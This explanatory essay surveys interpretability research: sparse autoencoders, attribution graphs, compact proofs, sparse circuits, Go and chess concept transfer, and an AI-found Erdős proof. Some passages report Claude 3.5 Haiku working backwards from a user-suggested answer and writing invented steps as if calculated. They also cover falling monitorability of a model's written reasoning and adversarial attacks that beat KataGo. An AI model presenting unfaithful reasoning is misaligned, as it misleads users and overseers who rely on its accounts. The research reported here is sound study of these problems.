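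In 1997 a chess computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through huge numbers of moves. This dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Go followed a similar course 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers later replaced their hand-designed features with trained networks.

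Cyc is the best-known attempt to give a computer common sense by entering a vast number of facts and rules by hand. In a 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson defended the idea behind it and called the alternative, feeding raw data into the right architecture, "pure fantasy". Yudkowsky replied that he planned to build in much less than evolution gives a baby and let the system learn the rest.

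Trained networks have since outperformed systems like Cyc on almost every test of general ability, so Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about raw data. But Hanson had also said that an AI would have to inherit much of what people already know, and language models do this by training on text that people wrote. Both men would have been surprised by how little the engineers had to organise that knowledge first.

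Sutton's record shows that people are bad at writing down what a capable system needs to know, but not that understood systems always lose. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and people understand all the principles it used because programmers wrote it by hand, according to *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025). Search needs a great deal of computing, but its steps are easy to follow.

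Sutton goes further and says that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that people should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. His history supports letting machines find those contents, but it doesn't settle whether people can understand them afterwards. In the case of modular addition, people could understand what the machine had found.

In the same page from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to people who think intelligence can't be understood. They compare it to fire. Chemists know what fire is and engineers can control it, even though no one can predict which ember will fly off a burning log. Humans used the same kind of brain to chip stone axes and later to invent nuclear reactors, which suggests that the brain uses general principles rather than a separate trick for each task.

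That argument makes a theory of intelligence more likely, but the general principle could be just a good way of learning. A complete theory of it might explain why brains and networks can master new tasks, but not how either one recognises a tyre. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly concede that ChatGPT may have no complete and short description, because the machinery behind a single behaviour could be spread over a thousand places in the network.

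### What would count as a counterexample?

To refute Byrnes, someone would have to build a system that matched a large language model across a similarly wide range of tasks. Its makers would have to understand how it reached its answers well enough to predict, before testing it, what kinds of question it would get wrong. The system could hold more facts than anyone could read, but it could not pass its hard questions to a language model, because nobody would understand how those questions were answered.

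No system in use today appears to come close to matching the capabilities of learned systems while being understood by its engineers. Deep Blue's engineers understood how it worked, but it could only play chess. Later programs that learned by playing themselves, such as Leela Chess Zero, are much stronger at chess, and researchers can explain only part of how they choose moves. Pearl's graphical models can describe burglaries, diseases or traffic, but someone has to decide what counts as a burglary and encode the evidence for the model. People can sometimes understand a system after it has been trained, as they did with the modular-addition network, but that network can only do modular addition.

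No one has built an equally capable system that they understood, but this would be better evidence that it can't be done if many people were still trying. Since trained networks began to outperform hand-built systems, most of the money and talent has probably gone into making the networks larger. In 2008 Hanson warned that some systems may be "a mass of details" that people can master only by learning the details. Yudkowsky answered that whether a compact insight exists is a separate question from whether anyone is likely to find it in reasonable time. The failures of hand-built systems are fairly strong evidence that finding such an insight would take a long time, but much weaker evidence that none exists.

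## How much of a large model can researchers summarise today?

A short formula summarises a network that only does modular addition. Nobody has a comparable formula for a large language model, so researchers try to summarise the model piece by piece. They split its internal activity into features, trace how those features combine to produce a particular answer, and intervene on the model to check the trace. Each step leaves something out, and researchers can now roughly measure how much.

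### Splitting activity into features

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things. Researchers think this happens because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network trained to undo this mixing. It describes the model's activity at one point as the sum of a few features from a long list, each with its own pattern of activity.

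Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the list has three features with the patterns A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). If the layer's activity is (1.2, 1.6), it equals both 1.2 × A + 1.6 × B and 2 × C. Both descriptions are exact, but a sparse autoencoder's training favours the second because it uses fewer features. This gives the right answer only if the model uses few concepts at a time.

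In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on the activity of OpenAI's GPT-4. The autoencoder calculates a strength for every feature, keeps a fixed number of the strongest and sets the rest to zero. It then adds up the patterns of the features it kept. Training adjusts the patterns to shrink the gap between this sum and the real activity. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, but work out what a feature represents afterwards by reading the passages of text on which it is most active.

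To measure how much their description misses, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's real activity with the reconstructed activity and checked how much worse the model predicted text. On a common measure, the reconstruction kept 98.2% of the model's performance. But this measure compares the result with a model whose activity at that point is all zero, which is almost useless. If the normal loss were 2 and wiping out the activity raised it to 10, a score of 98.2% would mean a loss of about 2.14. Even an increase that small matters, because reducing a language model's loss slightly can take a great deal of extra training. They estimated that GPT-4 with the reconstructed activity was only as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation, even though they had replaced the activity at just one layer.

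An autoencoder with more features usually gives a better reconstruction. But one with a separate feature for every possible pattern of activity would reproduce the model perfectly without explaining anything about it.

The labels are another source of error. OpenAI's researchers mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" fits both phrases and can score well on an automatic test, but it also predicts activity in "bus stop", where there may be none. Even a good score may be weak evidence of what the model learned. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and report that, in several settings, features from networks with random weights scored about as well as those from trained networks. The same comparison weakened the claim about number detectors in image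 networks.

A different autoencoder may also find different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders kept about 94% to 98% of performance on the generous measure, but concludes that this doesn't guarantee reproducible features. Two different lists of concepts can therefore describe the same activity equally well, and an engineer who has only one might mistake it for the concepts the model itself uses.

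### Tracing a single answer

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. To show this, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses diagrams called attribution graphs. Their nodes are mostly features active on one prompt, and their arrows show how much each node contributes to others. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied the method to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

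The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but imitates a calculation instead of describing activity at one point. It predicts the output of a layer of neurons from the layer's input, using a few features at a time. Each feature can also help predict the outputs of later layers. For Haiku, they used 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on each token.

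They then ran the model on a prompt, keeping its attention steps as they were, and added an "error node" wherever the features failed to reproduce the model's real activity. An arrow's strength is the activity of the feature it starts from multiplied by the weight of the connection. If a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 2 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1 to "Texas". A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers used a program to remove the nodes and arrows that matter least to the answer, then grouped similar features by hand.

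Lindsey and colleagues used this method on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph showed "Dallas" features contributing to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour "Austin". This suggests that the model did not simply recall a similar sentence it had memorised. The graph also showed that the model used a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside these steps.

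To check the trace, the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in the real model. The "Texas" features weakened as predicted, while those for naming a capital hardly changed. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised sentence about Dallas can't explain.

Some traces surprised the researchers. When Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. The researchers had expected it to pick a rhyme only at the end of that line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They found such rhyme features in about half the poems they examined.

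### How much the traces leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That estimate is subjective, and they didn't choose the prompts at random. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the neurons in a small 18-layer model with features, without error nodes. The resulting model chose the same next token as the original for 50% of the test prompts. They excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so the match on ordinary text would probably be higher. The features failed to reproduce 11.5% of the small model's activity on average, and 21.7% of Haiku's.

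With the error nodes in place, the traced version always matches the original on the prompt in question. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this match is guaranteed, because the error nodes absorb whatever the features miss. The match therefore doesn't show that the features explain the model's behaviour. The review also describes a study of features in which the circuits that researchers actually interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. Removing error nodes severely disrupted the model.

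Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the important inputs to the graph's nodes that comes from features rather than errors. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only paths that run through features all the way from the prompt to the answer. Small gaps add up along such a path, so if features explain 90% of each of five links, they explain only 59% of the whole chain. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61.

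In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) reported results for Qwen3-8B-Base, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. Their features left 27.07% of the variation in the neurons' output unexplained, compared with 32.17% for the method Anthropic had used, even though that method kept more features active. Their graphs also had higher completeness and replacement scores. Most of the reduction in unexplained variation came from a different rule for choosing which features to keep active. With the same number of active features in every layer, the rule left 27.64% unexplained, and letting the number vary between layers reduced this by only about half a percentage point.

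The model's middle layers are the hardest to describe, even in the newest graphs. When every layer got the same number of features, more than 40% of the variation in layers 15 to 19 remained unexplained, and the new method reduced this by less than two percentage points. This doesn't show that Qwen is harder to describe than Haiku, because Anthropic used about 25 times as many features for Haiku.

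Making a graph short enough to read leaves out more of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues report how completeness fell as they removed nodes from the graph for a prompt that ended in an unfinished acronym.

| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (usual setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Even 55 nodes is a lot to keep in mind for one acronym, so the published diagrams are simpler still.

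The graphs can also miss the most interesting part of a calculation. They record what information the attention steps moved, but not why. Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where option B was 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature for the correct option, but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Haiku also refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malicious software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why it refused.

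Generalising from one prompt to another is difficult too. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The model may have a general procedure for saying "during" that the transcoder has divided among many narrow features, or it may have no such procedure.

Interventions catch some mistakes, but they also have limits. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature, the effects were similar to the trace's predictions one layer later but diverged more with each further layer. An intervention can also succeed through a route that is inactive in normal use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment that changed a model's answer as intended in this way, which showed what could control the answer but not what ordinarily produced it.

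### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

A stricter test is whether an explanation can replace running the network. Someone who knows how a network works should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a measurement, on the basis that a good explanation should allow a short proof that guarantees high accuracy.

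Researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Running a network on every input proves its accuracy, but the proof is very long and requires no understanding of how the network works.

The researchers then looked inside each network and found that its attention step gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is one smaller. The network copies the number with the most weight. For the input 50, 49, 10 and 3, about 77% of the weight goes to 50, about 23% to 49 and almost none to 10 and 3.

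Knowing how the parts fit together shortens the proof. The attention step takes a weighted average, so the researchers could show that a network that is right on certain simpler inputs must also be right on mixtures of them. For example, to cover the input 10, 50, 3 and 7, they only need to check inputs made only from 50, 7 and 10, and inputs made only from 50, 7 and 3. An even shorter proof also uses the fact that a number's attention weight depends almost entirely on its size.

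| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| How the parts combine | About 34 million | 95.31% |
| The attention pattern as well | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The choice of proof doesn't affect the networks' accuracy. The guarantee falls because a proof must allow for the worst case in anything it doesn't explain. Suppose a calculation has 100 errors of size 0.1, each as likely to be positive as negative. If the errors are independent, they will typically add up to about 1, but a proof based only on their size must allow for a total of 10.

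The main obstacle in practice was that when researchers simplified several parts of a network separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one. They couldn't explain why the errors didn't build up, except by doing the full calculation. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for this that a person could understand. If so, a researcher could know a network's method and still be unable to guarantee much about the result.

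Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues got better guarantees for networks that fitted the simple account of attention more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs as a test of any explanation of a network's mechanism, because they measure both the explanation's accuracy and its simplicity. So far, the example involves only toy networks with one layer. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers through which unexplained errors could build up, and nobody can define "answers the question well" as precisely as "names the largest number".

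### Networks trained to be readable

Engineers can train a network with fewer connections instead of describing a tangled one afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI by forcing most of a network's weights to be exactly zero. A layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others normally has a million weights. If each unit keeps only five connections, there are 5,000 to examine.

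The researchers then gave the network simple tasks and cut it down to the smallest circuit that still reached a set level of performance. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives an example from Python code, where a piece of text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, and likewise for double marks. The circuit records which kind of mark opened the text, and an attention step copies that information to the end.

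The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those the researchers extracted from ordinary networks with a similar overall loss, according to the report, as quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI experiment finds that sparse models could give AI builders the tools*. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections.

These circuits also avoid a weakness of attribution graphs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* argues that feature-based methods get readable results by setting aside complicated calculations that nobody fully understands, so the results may partly reflect the researchers' choice of description. A sparse network's circuit consists of the network's own neurons and weights, without a transcoder.

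For a network of a given size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits easier to read but the network worse at predicting text. Larger networks improve this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a tiny number compared with current language models. In a post about the work, also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao says that such networks are extremely expensive to train and run, and that developers are unlikely ever to train leading models this way from scratch.

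Explaining a circuit for one task is also easier than explaining a whole network. The same weight can do different jobs on different kinds of text, so a researcher who studies only quotation marks would miss a weight's other jobs. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a follow-up from 2026, therefore uses language models to work out what individual weights do across all the training data. If this works, it will bring researchers closer to a full account of a small sparse network, though not of the much larger models people use.

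### Is a full explanation still the aim?

Some researchers see this record as the early stage of a science that is advancing quickly. In a few years they have gone from studying networks that do modular arithmetic, the kind of addition used on a clock, to studying a commercial language model, where they have found mechanisms they didn't expect. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

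The work is also becoming less laborious. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained researcher can sometimes spot the main mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in an hour or two, not counting the checks. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes how language models can do the labelling and grouping. Its evidence comes from one model and 15 reference graphs, but some such method will be necessary because people could not label millions of graphs by hand.

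Other researchers have lowered their aims in response to the same results. In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems on which it could make measurable progress. Nanda, who leads the team, had fully reverse-engineered the modular-addition network, so he had no obvious reason to be biased against such work. He said in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He doesn't expect researchers ever to understand enough of a model's messy details to give robust guarantees about it.

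He still thinks partial understanding is valuable. The introduction to his July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be enough to muddle through, if researchers combine it with other methods. The team advises starting with the simplest tools, such as asking the model questions or reading its written reasoning, and inventing new ones only when those fail.

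Some evidence supports that advice. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on a Claude model's awareness that it was being tested, in which pushing the model's activity in a chosen direction worked better than more complex methods. Lamsiyah and colleagues report another comparison, in which researchers tried to make a model answer in a chosen language. Adjusting its activity directly scored 84.5, while adjusting sparse-autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the features may not be the only reason for the gap.

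Critics answer that a tool can be useful without explaining how a model works. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability research by whether it improves a chosen practical measure. A method can improve that measure without revealing why it works, and then nobody knows when it will stop working. On the *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* page, one commenter on DeepMind's announcement notes that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, especially before inventing them. This is a fair defence of basic research, but it doesn't show that there is such a theory to find in a large network.

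The value of a partial explanation depends on what an engineer wants from it. If she finds a dangerous mechanism and confirms it with an intervention, it hardly matters that she can't explain the rest of the model. Finding nothing is much less informative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has such a mechanism, and her method would detect it 25% of the time if it were there. Finding nothing would lower the chance only to 7.7%, compared with 1.1% if the method worked 90% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their own method found no problem, that would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

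Present methods therefore support Nanda's position better than the hope of a complete account, at least for models in use now. The measured gaps have shrunk somewhat, but the missing parts are often the ones engineers would most like to see. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that the gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it may widen as models grow. Steady progress in interpretability would not close this gap if models improved faster.

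### Can a model's written reasoning serve as its summary?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is much shorter than any graph of the model's activity, and anyone can read it. If it also accurately described how the model reached its answer, it would summarise that process better than anything interpretability researchers have produced.

A model's written reasoning is sometimes part of the calculation. A model that works out 17 × 24 by writing "340 + 68" can use those numbers to produce the total, and writing out the steps helps large models with mathematical problems. Written reasoning can also reveal something its readers didn't know. For example, OpenAI found evidence in what GPT-5.2 wrote before answering a test problem that the model had prior knowledge of it.

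But a model's plausible explanation of its answer may have little to do with what happened inside the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying digits when it had added the numbers another way. Lindsey and colleagues traced a more troubling case, in which the model took a target answer and worked backwards to an intermediate value that would produce it. For example, if the last step of a problem is to multiply by 5 and a user suggests that the answer is 4, working backwards gives 0.8. The model can then write 0.8 as though it had calculated it, and the whole solution will look correct to a reader who doesn't check that value.

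Researchers can test how a model's written reasoning relates to its answer without looking inside the model. They can change an answer suggested in the prompt and see whether the intermediate values in the reasoning change with it, or alter a step in the reasoning and see whether the final answer changes too. If the final answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need that step to produce it. These tests have to be repeated for different models and tasks, because a model may depend on its written steps for a long calculation but not for a short one.

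Engineers also cannot assume that newer models' reasoning will be as informative as older models'. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a decrease in monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from evidence such as a model's written reasoning.

Researchers can also have a language model describe internal activity in words, instead of relying on what it writes for the user. *Understanding AI from the Inside* covers several such methods, including one that trains a model to answer questions about a network's internal activity. The answers are as easy to read as written reasoning, but they come from another learned algorithm, and researchers still need interventions to check whether they are true.

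## Can people learn what a system has learned?

People can learn from a trained system without tracing its features or reading its weights. Chess players study a program's moves, and mathematicians read a model's proofs. In *The Legibility Problem*, the computational biologist Matthew Carter treats understanding what AI systems produce as a separate problem from understanding what happens inside them. A student who works out 17 × 24 on paper knows why a calculator's answer is right, even if she doesn't know how the calculator got it. People might likewise come to understand a system's results and still know almost nothing about its learned algorithm.

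### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles at the board game Go, by four games to one. In the second game, AlphaGo astonished the commentators with move 37. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000.

AlphaGo could make that estimate because its designers had first trained it on thousands of expert games. Its search scored each possible move by an estimate of how good it was, plus a bonus that was larger for moves people were likely to play. The bonus shrank each time the search returned to a move, so the estimated value counted for more and more. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that move 37 must have had a very high value to overcome such a low probability.

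People may still be able to understand a move they are unlikely to play. In the fourth game, Lee played a brilliant move that Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* also gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and he won. Players have examined both moves ever since. They can play out the continuations and see what move 37 achieved, but this doesn't show them how the network came to value it so highly.

### Did Go players improve?

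Professional Go players have learned a good deal from programs like AlphaGo. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to grade more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. Players made better decisions after such programs appeared, and they tried more previously unseen moves.

The new Go programs probably caused human players to improve. *Computers and chess masters*, a review, describes an earlier study in which players with access to the programs improved significantly, while players in the Korean army, who had no access, did not. The review also cites research in which move quality was roughly stable until a free program came out in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved the most.

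A player can make better moves without understanding the game better, by memorising a program's openings. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched a program's choices much more often since 2017, which suggests that some of the improvement is copying. Even the novel moves may be copies, since a program's idea is new to professional play the first time a professional uses it.

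People have not become as strong as the systems either. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* says that no human has reached a rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, reached 5,185. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 1,285 points lower than an opponent should win about one game in 1,600.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

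People who study a program's games tend to notice the ideas they already have words for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, therefore searched inside AlphaZero for chess concepts that people did not have. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had already found many human concepts in its network, although it had never seen a human game.

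Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and prefers one line of play to the others. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept lay behind each preference, and that it corresponded to a direction in the network's activity. Write z⁺ for the list of numbers in one layer at some step of the preferred line, and z⁻ for the same list in a rejected line. A direction v is a candidate concept if, at every step,

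v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose the layer has three numbers, which are 2, 1 and 0 in the preferred line and 1, 1 and 2 in the rejected one. The direction (1, 0, 0) passes because it scores 2 on the preferred line and 1 on the rejected one, while (0, 0, 1) fails because it scores 0 and 2. Many directions usually pass, and the method favours those with few non-zero entries. If a plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality.

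The researchers applied this to positions where one version of AlphaZero disagreed with a somewhat stronger version about the best move. They chose these positions because they thought ideas learned late in training were more likely to be new to people. Most of the resulting directions were not useful, so the researchers needed two filters.

To test whether a concept could be taught, researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained this version on some of the examples, tested it on others, and compared its improvement with the improvement from training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

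To test novelty, the researchers recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games, and found the main directions of variation in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reproduced it more accurately than the grandmasters' did, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the earlier filter, leaving fewer than 20 of every 1,000 original candidates. The test defines novelty as a statistical property of the network's activity, so a player may still have had the same idea before.

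Four leading grandmasters then tried to find AlphaZero's move in puzzles based on three or four concepts each. Afterwards they studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any description of the concepts, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
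| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for this mix of rises and falls. The gain is still probably not due to luck, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

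The study also had no human control group. The researchers compared their student network with one trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero puzzles. The players may have learned only to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that such experienced players routinely look for non-obvious ideas. At least one participant also knew AlphaZero well. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, names the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik as one of the four grandmasters, and he had co-written the study that found human concepts in AlphaZero.

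In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, so that Black would drive it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could later sacrifice the queen and still have the better position. Without that advance, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept and two of the next four.

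Nobody has yet put the concept fully into words. Schut and colleagues offer a description but say it may miss some of the concept's depth, and that it isn't immediately clear what the puzzles have in common. If the grandmasters did learn the concept, they learned it from examples, much as a network does. They learned something about AlphaZero's chess but very little about how its network computes.

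### The ring that beats superhuman Go programs

Anyone who learns from a superhuman program has to assume that it is usually right, but strong play can hide a serious gap. Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo, a free Go program far stronger than any human. The attacker won by luring KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring, rather than by playing Go well.

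In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo did not respond to the threat to a ring of its stones until it was too late to save them, and the attack could succeed even when KataGo used ten million steps of search for each move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

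This is a case of engineer oversight, because the builders had taken KataGo's results as a sign that it understood a basic part of the game. KataGo learned by playing itself, so it probably faced few opponents that aimed for such positions. Matches against programs trained in the same way would not have exposed the problem. The attacker's weights are no easier to read than KataGo's, but a person can describe its strategy in one sentence and carry it out.

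KataGo's developer then added examples of the attack to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developer added more examples, and another attacker won 56% against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was searching 16 times as many steps per move as in the earlier test. The new attacks used different shapes inside the ring, all of which people handle easily. The extra training made KataGo harder to beat, but the program seems to have learned about particular kinds of ring, whereas a person who understands the idea can recognise it in any shape.

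### A cue that people had not seen

Outside games, people sometimes have to learn from a system whose answers they can't explain at all. A nerve cell signals to other cells by releasing a chemical, called a neurotransmitter, at junctions called synapses. The chemical largely determines whether the signal excites or inhibits the receiving cell, so biologists need to know it to make sense of a map of the brain's wiring. The electron microscope images they use to make such maps show synapses in great detail, but people saw nothing obvious in them that identified the chemical.

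*Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* (Eckstein, Bates and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that predicts which of six neurotransmitters a fruit fly neuron uses. It learned from images of neurons whose neurotransmitters were already known from other methods. In the preprint, it was right for 87% of individual synapses and 94% of whole neurons, which it classified by combining its answers for their synapses.

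If errors at different synapses were independent, a majority vote over 25 synapses would be wrong for fewer than one neuron in 100,000. The network was wrong for about 6 in 100, so its errors must be concentrated in certain neurons. That is a good reason to find out what information it used. Like the pneumonia network that recognised hospitals, it could have relied on something that merely accompanies the right answer, such as the family of cells a neuron belongs to.

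The published paper partly identifies the cue. The researchers used a second network to alter images until the classifier's answer changed from one neurotransmitter to another, then looked for the smallest alteration that caused the change. They found subtle but statistically significant differences in synapse structure. People had missed something visible in the images, and the network helped them find it. In learning why the classifier's answers were right, the researchers also learned part of how it worked.

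Biologists have used the classifier without a complete explanation of how it predicts neurotransmitters from images. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*, a study of the fly's visual system, says that such images give no direct information about neurotransmitters, but uses the classifier because of its impressive accuracy. This counts against Carter's claim that people can't deploy discoveries they can't interpret. So does his own example of metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken although nobody fully understands how it works.

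### A proof that experts could use

A mathematical proof, unlike a move or a classification, contains the reasons for its conclusion. In 1966 Paul Erdős and two colleagues posed a problem about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The numbers from 1,000 to 1,999 form one, because even doubling the smallest gives a number outside the set. The problem concerns the sum of 1/(n log n), using natural logarithms, over every number n in a primitive set. For 1,000 to 1,999 the sum is about 0.096.

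The conjecture, now known as Erdős problem 1196, is that when every member of a primitive set is at least x, the total can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. The mathematician Jared Lichtman had proved a weaker limit in 2023, which was about 40% too high according to heise online's *Creative solution*.

In 2026 Liam Price, an amateur, gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* says he got the solution from a single prompt, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that the model worked for about 80 minutes. According to Nature, people who had tried the problem before began by restating it in terms of probability, while the model worked with the original formulation. Mathematicians who studied the proof then connected it to Markov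 chains, random processes in which each step depends only on the current position.

The central idea is a random walk that starts at a very large number and repeatedly divides by a power of a prime. From a number n, it chooses each power of a prime p that divides n with probability log p / log n. From 12, for example, it divides by 2 or by 4 with probability 0.28 each and by 3 with probability 0.44. Every number reached divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can land on at most one member of a primitive set. If the walk starts in a suitable way, its chance of landing on a given large number n is approximately 1/(n log n). The total in the conjecture is therefore roughly the chance that the walk lands on the set, and a chance can't be more than 1.

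Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, wrote that the proof revealed a connection nobody had described before, and that this would be a contribution that "goes well beyond the solution of this particular Erdos problem". He, Lichtman, Price and five others then wrote *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026) to digest the proof. They used its method to prove another conjecture from 1966 and to give a short proof of a related theorem. Their ability to apply the method to new problems is good evidence that they understood it.

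They also think the method had gone unnoticed since a paper Erdős published in 1935. If so, the experts had missed something fairly simple, which helps explain how a model solved in 80 minutes a problem they had failed to solve for decades. People understood the result within weeks, but they still don't know how GPT-5.4 Pro came up with the idea.

### What a checked proof guarantees

Mathematicians can now be sure of a result without understanding either the proof or the system that produced it. Lean is a computer language for writing proofs that a program can check step by step against the rules of logic. If the check succeeds, the theorem follows from the axioms, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. Similarly, anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that they are factors of 8,051, but the multiplication doesn't show how someone found them. People still have to check that the formal statement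 means what they intended, because a proof of a slightly different theorem would also pass.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten new results from one of its models, each with a Lean proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model generated the mathematical arguments, while people at the company helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs. Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that OpenAI also released the model's narration of its thinking for each result.

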